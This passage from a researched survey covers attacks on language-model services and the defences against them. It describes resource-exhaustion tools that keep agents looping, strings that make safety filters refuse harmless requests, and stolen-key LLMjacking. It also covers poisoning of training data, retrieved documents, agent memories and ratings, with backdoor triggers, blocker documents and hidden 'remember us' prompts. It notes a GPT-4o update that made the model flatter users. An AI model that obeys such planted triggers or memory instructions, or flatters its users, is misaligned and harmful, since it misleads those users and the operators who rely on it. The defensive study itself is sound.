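The attack also hurt other users. Peak use of the KV cache rose from less than 1% to between 35% and 74%, and an unrelated workload on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulated agent that needed only one tool per task. Results from a deployed agent were much lower. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack called Clawdrain multiplied token use by six or seven in a realistic installation of the agent OpenClaw.

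Agents are also expensive because of what they reread. The model usually needs earlier tool results to decide what to do next, so the agent's software sends them again with every call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, the total input over N calls is

N · P + T · N(N − 1)/2

If the starting prompt is 1,000 tokens (P) and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context (T), ten calls process 100,000 input tokens and 100 calls process 10 million. A hostile tool can increase T by padding its results and the number of calls (N) by suggesting another check.

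In 243 test runs, Zhang, Xia and colleagues recorded sessions whose total input was up to 14,293 times that of the first call. The difference in cost was smaller. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, 136 times the 2.5 cents of the most expensive normal session. An attacker would need thousands of such sessions to do serious damage to a large company, though an agent that runs automatically all day might well produce that many.

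A tool can keep an agent running even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a flat subscription for an office agent and is allowed to add a tool. The customer asks the agent to create a chat channel and to confirm, before finishing, that the staff directory is up to date. The added tool accurately reports whether any changes are pending. If other people keep editing the directory, some changes are always pending, so the agent keeps checking.

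The number of calls rose from five to 200, the most the researchers allowed, on the model Qwen3.8-27B. In a shorter test with a limit of 40 turns, they changed one element at a time:

| Setting | Median tool calls |
|---|---|
| Original request, with the added tool available | 4 |
| Request for confirmation, without the added tool | 7 |
| Both, with no further changes to the directory | 5 |
| Both, with constant changes | 40 |

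Neither the request nor the tool does much harm alone, so each is hard to detect separately. Five commercial or open-source scanners flagged none of 22 such tools, and the best of four research detectors flagged six. Restricting the tool to checking changes that existed when the agent first asked would help. With that rule, the agent stopped after 22 calls.

On five sets of office tasks, the average increase was about fourfold for Sonnet 5 and 19-fold for Qwen. But on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to more than 2,700, the largest increase in the study.

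Contradictory instructions can also leave agents stuck. In an example from *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a tool's description requires the agent to refresh its session right after connecting to a database, but refreshing breaks the connection. An agent that writes its own code keeps rewriting the program and never runs the query. A person who had to approve each attempt would probably notice the loop.

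### Filters that refuse honest requests

Many providers run a second model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. An attacker can deny service by making this filter block harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short, innocent-looking strings that would trigger a filter wherever they appeared. With access to the filter's weights, they found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, reject more than 97% of users' requests.

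The attacker has to get the text that triggers the filter into other people's prompts, for example by tampering with a template that an application adds to every message. Limits on tokens or spending don't help, because blocked requests may never reach the main model and the attack uses hardly any computation. An operator could instead watch for a sudden rise in refusals and test whether the requests still fail without the template. Loosening the filter would restore service but also let through some of the requests it should block.

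### What caused the outages

The best-known outages attributed to attacks were probably caused mainly by the volume of traffic, not by specially written prompts. On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API suffered a major outage, followed by further interruptions. On its status page, OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" (distributed denial of service, a flood of traffic from many machines). A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, but OpenAI didn't name an attacker.

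OpenAI had also launched several products two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that heavy demand would probably make the service unstable. The company's statement supports the view that an attack contributed to the outage, but it doesn't confirm who carried out the attack or show how much of the disruption came from it rather than from new customers.

DeepSeek restricted new registrations on 27 January 2025, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's free-app chart in the United States, so many real people were also trying to register. The Chinese security company QiAnXin later reported observing DDoS attacks on DeepSeek, including some from known botnets (networks of hijacked devices). QiAnXin's report is stronger evidence of an attack than DeepSeek's statement alone, but in early February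 DeepSeek also stopped customers from adding money to their API accounts, this time citing a shortage of server capacity.

A conventional flood of traffic can take down a chatbot's website or login page without making the model compute anything. Defenders usually filter such traffic before it reaches the GPUs, using the same services that protect other websites. Those services would not detect anything unusual in a single valid request for a very long answer.

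### Stolen keys and LLMjacking

Someone who steals a customer's API key or cloud password can use expensive models at that customer's expense, which is cost harvesting in the wider sense. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking and described intruders who broke into a server through an old software flaw, found cloud account credentials and checked which language models the account could use. The intruders also used a reverse proxy, a program that passes other people's requests through the stolen account. Such a proxy lets its operator sell access without revealing the credentials to buyers.

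Sysdig estimated that an attack like the one it described could, at worst, cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. This assumes the thief uses the account's full allowance of Claude 2 in every available region. Another company, Permiso, recorded a much lower figure in 2024 when it deliberately exposed a key to an Amazon account. Strangers used the key for more than 75,000 model calls, mostly for sexual role-play chats, and Permiso was billed about $3,500, or less than five cents per call.

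In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit in Virginia against ten unnamed defendants in a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including Azure OpenAI, and wrote software to get round the safety restrictions. It says they then resold access, along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four of the alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the case shows that a victim can disrupt a resale business by seizing its infrastructure.

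Thieves also use stolen keys for further break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, thought to be linked to the group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys from several companies' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of them had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The owner of a stolen key may therefore face a bill and have to explain why its account was used in an attack.

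### Limits and what they cost honest users

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, included "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry covers service failures, runaway bills and copying a model through its API, because all three are easier to bring about when an application doesn't limit users' requests. It replaced an earlier entry that covered only denial of service. Its recommendations include limits on input size, request rates, running time and the resources available to each user.

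A limit on output tokens is the simplest defence against Engorgio, AutoDoS and poisoned fine-tuning. In the earlier example, a limit of 4,000 output tokens would keep the 50 hostile requests to about 205,000 cached tokens and leave room for 397 ordinary requests instead of 100. But someone who wants a 10,000-token report would have to ask for it in three parts, and the server would reread the earlier parts each time. For reasoning models, the limit has to include the hidden reasoning. If reasoning about a decoy reaches the limit, the user may pay for an empty answer.

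Unlike a token limit, a time limit becomes stricter when the server is busy. If an attack halves the server's speed, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a legitimate task that normally takes six minutes will take twelve and exceed a ten-minute limit.

Limits on tool calls stop endless loops, but no single limit suits every task. The following figures from Yu and colleagues cover four models each:

| Set of tasks | Normal calls | Calls under attack |
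|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 2 | 16–120 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 5–6 | 26–201 |
| TheAgentCompany | 7.5–9.5 | 40 |
| Toolathlon | 28–40 | 40–65.5 |

A limit of 20 calls would let typical runs in the first three sets finish while stopping most of the attacks early, but it would also cut off typical legitimate runs in Toolathlon. An operator could set a separate limit for each kind of task if it can tell the kind of each request in advance.

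Zhou and colleagues object that such limits only throttle an attack, since a hostile tool can adapt and use up whatever the limit allows. They are right, and a task that normally takes 260 tokens would still cost 31 times as much under a limit of 8,000. But a known maximum is most of what someone worried about the bill needs. The objection matters more to a service with many users, where thousands of tasks could all reach their limits.

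Budgets in dollars have a similar problem with long tasks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks, and with a fixed budget of 10 cents per task it completed only 13. It completed 22 under a policy that authorised more spending as long as the agent was making progress. Together with limits on prompt size, history growth and repeated calls, the policy also contained every recurring attack they replayed. These attacks were recordings that couldn't react to the defence, so a hostile tool designed to fake progress might do better.

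Shortening the history also saves money: keeping it in full raised the average cost of a session by 21–36%. But deleting old tool results breaks tasks that depend on them. Two models each completed only 2 of 12 such tasks with deletion, compared with 10 and 11 with a compressed history.

Few tool developers had adopted any of these safeguards. Zhang, Xia and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for MCP tools and found visible signs of the safeguards in only 71. The scan couldn't detect limits that a company applies elsewhere in its systems.

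Filtering retrieved text is a more direct defence against decoys, but it can also remove useful information. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o delete irrelevant parts of each document. This removed the extra reasoning caused by decoys written for a particular document, but accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 60% without an attack. With general-purpose decoys, the amount of reasoning stayed high and accuracy fell to zero, possibly because the filter deleted the wrong text. Paraphrasing the documents worked better, bringing reasoning down to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal amount, with accuracy of 40–50%. Three commercial or open filters for malicious prompts had no effect on the decoys.

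A provider needs limits for each customer as well as for each request, to protect customers from one another. Counting requests isn't enough, because if a hostile request runs for 318 seconds, an attacker can keep 50 running at once by sending one about every six seconds, which is well within many ordinary limits. Counting tokens is better, and counting memory used over time would be better still.

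A fixed quota also leaves hardware idle when few people are using the service. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng et al., 2023) proposed a scheduler that avoids this. It counts the tokens it has processed for each customer, giving output tokens more weight, and next admits a request from the waiting customer with the lowest count. If 99 honest customers and one attacker all have requests waiting, the attacker gets about 1% of the service, however many requests the attacker sends. An honest customer with a large job also gets only about 1% then, but can use the spare capacity when the others have nothing waiting.

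The scheduler treats each account as a separate customer, so an attacker with 99 accounts would get half the service in this example. Running requests also keep their cache memory until they finish, unless the server can interrupt them, so the provider may need to limit each account's share of the cache.

Admission control means refusing or delaying a request before it starts if the server may not have room for it. This is difficult because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. If the server in the earlier example reserved 16,000 tokens for every request, it could never run out of memory halfway through, but it could accept only 62 requests at a time instead of 500. Asking customers to state a maximum length partly solves this, because those who need only short answers can reserve less, but customers with long tasks would wait longer for a place.

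Spending alarms can shorten an attack but not prevent it. At Sysdig's worst-case rate of $46,000 a day, a thief could spend $46,000 before an alarm that checks the bill once a day goes off. An hourly check would limit the loss to about $1,900 plus whatever the thief spends before someone reacts. An automatic cut-off removes the reaction delay, but it also shuts down the company's own application, and a busy day could trigger it even when there is no theft.

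Restricting what a key can do causes honest users less trouble. A company that needs one small model in one region can block its keys from using anything else, which would prevent most of the spending in Sysdig's estimate. A key that expires after an hour is also worth much less to a thief than one that works for three weeks. Neither measure shortens answers, and neither interrupts a long task as long as the software can renew its key while it runs.

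## Poisoned training data, documents and memories, 2023–2026

A language model learns from text during training, and after deployment it may also look up documents or save notes from earlier conversations. An attacker who can get hostile text into the training data, documents or notes can change what the model says without breaking into the owner's systems. Limits on tokens and spending don't help against this kind of attack.

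### Expired domains and timed edits

Developers train models on datasets with up to billions of items from the web, too many for people to check. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change some of this data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an outsider could do this and what it would cost.

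Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, often years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

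To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

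Wikipedia is harder to poison this way because volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site. In 2022 the English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer undid it minutes later.

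Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a Wikipedia snapshot would copy an article. From records of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get hostile text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. They didn't edit any articles, and they expected Wikipedia's rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They also checked two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

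### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments had measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which made large models look fairly safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

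Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, which amounts to a denial of service for any prompt containing the trigger.

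The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't protect them. One possible reason is that large models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

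Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 analysis, concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a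 frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

### From a web comment to a training set

An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data has to post many more, because developers discard most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many, for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

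- 3.4% of the web pages in their sample had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for length, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through. Automated posting software could feasibly do this.

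Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into stored copies of pages and never posted any. Their estimate may therefore be too high, since real sites can block automated posts in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. The estimate also depends on one openly published set of filters. They used the same calculation to rule out online advertisements as a route, because advertisement text doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

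### Larger tests in 2026

A backdoor in an agent can do more damage than gibberish, but it is harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared.

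With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never did this in any of five training runs. With poison making up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents, the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent depended heavily on the trigger:

| Trigger | Prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts | Single attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file path containing a company's name | 92.7% | 50.9% |
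| A rare string of characters | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline rate of about 92% allows 32 attempts per prompt. That allowance is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users to supply the trigger, but the lower rate applies to someone running a single task.

The wording of the poisoned text mattered even more. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the hostile rule as a fact, for example in an imitation of a programmer's notes. When the poisoned text was instead sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned response but does not change a learned belief.

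With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack worked at least once on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of single attempts. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to a complicated action that has to survive several more stages of training. There is better evidence, at least for fine-tuning, for the broader claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to plant a hidden tool call in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. From about 1,000 examples, the attack often succeeded.

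Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they used poison to make models prefer one brand to another. The poison initially raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion), but after clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Neither trend is strong evidence about frontier models, because all the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones and learning a general preference is different from learning a triggered command.

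### Documents that a system retrieves

Many companies connect a language model to a collection of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it too, finds the k documents with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on them.

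A poisoned document must be similar enough to the question to rank among the top k retrieved, and it must change the answer even though the other retrieved documents are unpoisoned. An attacker can meet the first condition simply by beginning the document with the expected question, since any text is very similar to itself. The attacker can then use the rest of the document to change the answer.

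*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested the planting of hostile texts in a collection of 2.68 million texts. Five hostile texts per question were enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. If a system retrieves five documents, these texts can take all five places and leave the model with no genuine source. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports successful attacks with only one text per question.

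A business with bad reviews may only need the system to give no answer, rather than a false one. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls a document that prevents an answer a "blocker". A refusal is less suspicious than a false statement because language models often say they lack information, and a refusal gives users nothing to check.

The search for a blocker starts with the question followed by 50 meaningless tokens. Each round tries 32 random replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each version in place, and keeps the version whose answer is most like a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses. But the search took 160 rounds on average, or more than 5,000 queries, and the attacker has to be able to edit the document before each query.

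One blocker among five retrieved documents stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, the document collection and the kind of refusal. The six models tested were open and small or medium-sized. In a much smaller test of ten questions, blockers made for GPT-4o worked once, and those made for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash worked three times each. A blocker made for one open model worked on another at most 19% of the time.

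The attack also assumes the attacker knows the exact wording of the question. That is plausible for a standard form a company fills in every month, but less so for a public chatbot. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, perhaps because they refuse more readily.

### Agent memories

The owner of a document collection can delete a poisoned document. If an agent has long-term memory, it may already have copied the hostile text into its own notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two equations:

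M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Before each session t, the agent uses the user's request x_t to select notes c_t from its memory M. After the session, it updates M using τ_t, a record of everything that happened in the session, including what its tools returned.

Suppose an AI travel agent reads a hotel's web page on Monday, and a hidden sentence on it claims that the user always prefers this hotel. If the agent saves the claim as a preference, it may recommend the hotel on Friday without visiting the page again. It may also save the recommendation, leaving two notes in its memory in favour of the hotel. By contrast, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) affects only the current answer, as *MemPoison* (2026) points out.

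Some published attacks are less realistic than this example. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that many assume direct access to the memory or to the user's account. The Zombie Agents attack works through web pages but has to store the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that deletes duplicates would stop it. Many agents save only selected facts, and *MemPoison* reports that earlier attacks failed against such selection and presents a new attack designed to get past it.

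Selecting which notes an agent saves and retrieves makes it harder to attack, but also limits what it can remember for its user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve notes more readily perform better on long tasks but are also easier to poison.

### User ratings

Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. They often first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who supplies false judgements can corrupt the reward model and, through it, the language model.

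Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used this method to plant a trigger that made a model obey harmful requests. About 5% of the judgements had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive both stages of training. For a company that collects 100,000 judgements a month, that would be 5,000 poisoned ones. It isn't clear whether the share or the number matters here. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of this stage didn't vary the mix of clean and poisoned data.

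A single persistent user may also be able to influence a model through feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose at random between a true and a false answer, then gave a thumbs-up whenever it chose the false one. After training on this feedback, the model was more likely to give the false answer to users who hadn't asked for it. The attack only works if the developer trains on ratings without checking them, and few companies publish how they handle ratings.

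### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through websites is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. NewsGuard based its test questions on claims the network was spreading.

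In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures with different questions. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%. Most of the citations came in answers to questions that few reliable sources had covered. This suggests that the chatbots found the sites through web search because there was little else to find. If so, choosing sources better could fix much of the problem without retraining.

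Some companies have tried to poison AI assistants' memories to promote themselves. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt that asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. That count does not measure how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a later recommendation because of it.

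### Why a test set misses a backdoor

A fixed test set can reveal general erosion, which lowers average accuracy, but rarely a backdoor, which hardly changes it.

Suppose 1 query in 100,000 contains the trigger. The chance that a random test set of 10,000 queries includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a backdoor trigger appears in one of every 100,000 queries, a service that handles 10 million queries a day would process about 100 that contain it. A defender testing randomly sampled queries would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including even one with the trigger. In a test of 10,000 queries, one wrong answer caused by the trigger would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and would look like any other error.

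Repeating the test with the same 10,000 queries doesn't improve the odds of detecting the poisoning. General benchmarks didn't reveal it in Hu and colleagues' tests either, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model scored 58.3%. Blocker documents are similarly hard to notice, since Shafran and colleagues' blockers were never retrieved for any question other than the ones they targeted.

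General erosion is much easier to measure. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, chance alone typically moves the score on 10,000 queries by about 0.3 points, so a fall to 87% is unmistakable. An attacker could instead lower accuracy by 0.2 points a month, which would look like noise each time but add up to 2.4 points after a year. The defender should compare each version with the oldest one known to be good, as well as with last month's. The same problem arose with network monitors whose baselines attackers shifted a little at a time.

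### Checking sources and filtering data

A dataset's maintainer can defend against expired domains by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. The user's software then discards any image whose hash has changed. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes. But harmless changes, such as when a website resizes or recompresses an image, also change the hash. One 2018 dataset had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million.

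A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so it wouldn't stop a hostile comment that was already on the page. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors make about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the edit and 90% within a day, so the delay would remove most of the vandalism.

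Filters have to be extremely good to stop an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents. If a filter catches 90% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through has to submit 2,500. If it catches 99%, the attacker has to submit 25,000. That is more work, but software can generate that many documents. A filter that also wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate documents would discard 10 million from a collection of a billion.

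Rewriting the training text with another language model was more selective in Graf and colleagues' tests. It removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues had used, but about two thirds of the false claims about brands survived. Developers could also strip out comments or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. This would close off the route that Graf and colleagues studied, but some useful discussions would be lost.

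Retrieval systems have a similar problem with text that reads normally. *PoisonedRAG* found that neither rewording nor a check for unusually high perplexity was enough to stop its attack. Shafran and colleagues' optimised blockers contain strings of unrelated words, which a perplexity check may well catch. The team also had GPT-4 write blockers in ordinary prose. One stopped the system from answering just by claiming that details of a film's location were hard to find. These blockers would probably pass the check, but they worked less often than the optimised ones in almost every test.

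### Voting with a guarantee

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that a limited amount of poison can't change the result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Each poisoned example belongs to only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. Turning one vote from the leading answer to its closest rival reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and its rival v₂, then m poisoned examples can't change the outcome as long as

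v₁ − v₂ > 2m

If 101 models vote 70 to 31, the lead is 39 votes, so no 19 poisoned examples can change the answer. The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, so an adaptive attacker can overcome this protection only by adding more of them.

The guarantee is hard to achieve for a language model. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the owner would need at least 501 models, and all of them would have to give the same answer. If they shared the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models, each would train on about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for about 26 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the original model has. Voting also works best with few possible answers, and two unpoisoned models rarely write the same paragraph.

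The idea is more practical for retrieved documents. Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. One hostile document out of five then has little influence if the other four agree. The method doesn't help if the attacker supplied all five documents, and it can suppress a correct answer that appears in only one honest document.

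### Monitoring and rollback

Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring what an agent does, since filters can't guarantee clean training data. Whatever the trigger is, their backdoor has to end in a command that downloads and runs a program. The agent's owner can block such commands, run them on an isolated machine or ask a person to approve them. These measures work even if nobody knows the backdoor exists, but they don't catch harm done only through words, such as a biased recommendation.

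If a defender finds poison, how hard it is to remove depends on where it is. The defender can usually delete a document from a retrieval system and update the index quickly. A memory is harder to clean, because the agent may have merged the poisoned note with legitimate ones or acted on it in later sessions. The safest method is to restore a copy of the memory saved before the agent first encountered the poison, but this also deletes everything useful the agent has learned since. An owner who records the source of each note can delete more selectively.

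Restoring an earlier version of a model's weights removes the poison only if that version is older than the poison. If the poison came in with recent user ratings, last month's version may be clean. If it was in the original web text, every version contains it, and the owner may have to train a new model from scratch. Further training on clean data is cheaper but unreliable. It weakened the language-switching backdoor and most of the brand preference, but left the file-path backdoor at full strength.

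### Telling an attack from a fault

There is very little public evidence that anyone has deliberately degraded the general quality of a live commercial language model. MITRE labels the technique "Realized", but the best-known possible example, Tay, is disputed. Most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve attempts to promote a particular claim or company rather than to make a model worse at everything. Companies may also keep attacks quiet, or fail to recognise them because several non-malicious causes produce the same decline.

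A defender can separate many of these causes by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Cause | What the defender would see | What would restore the earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in what users ask | Old test questions score as before, but recent ones score worse | Newer training data |
| A fault in the serving software | The same weights give worse answers on some machines | Repairing the software |
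| Poisoned documents | The same model scores worse with the current document collection | An earlier copy of the collection |
| A faulty update | Scores fall when the new version goes live | The previous version |
| Poisoned training data | Scores fall when the new version goes live | The previous version, or retraining without the hostile data |

A faulty update and poisoned training data look the same at first, and restoring the previous version fixes both. To tell them apart, the owner has to retrain the model without the suspicious data and see whether the problem disappears. Retraining a large model may cost more than the owner is willing to spend once the service is working again.

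In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o caused a fault that could easily have passed for an attack. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests. A coordinated group submitting false ratings might have produced much the same result, but OpenAI attributed the problem to its own training choices.

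In August and early September, users reported that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, as a poisoned model's might. Anthropic traced the decline to three separate faults in its serving infrastructure. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The company acknowledged that its usual evaluations had missed the problems users reported. The faults overlapped and affected different machines at different rates, which made the reports look inconsistent and delayed the diagnosis.

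An investigator can't prove from performance figures alone that someone degraded a model on purpose. They would also need to find the hostile data, show that removing it restores the model, and trace it to coordinated accounts or websites. Outsiders rarely have the training data and logs needed to do this, so they usually have to rely on the company's own explanation.

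## Large-scale distillation of frontier models, 2025–2026

A developer can learn from a rival's model without having its parameters, by training its own model on the rival model's answers. Since January 2025, American developers have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, and by September 2026 Anthropic and the US government had between them named eight.

### How answers become training data

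In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the student model reads a prompt and training makes the teacher's answer more probable, one token at a time. The student minimises

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.5.

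Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that APIs don't expose the information this requires, so he thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for the current practice. Text alone still carries some of that information. If the teacher writes "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%, a student that sees enough samples will learn roughly those proportions.

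Some researchers have openly published such work. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The paper was one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

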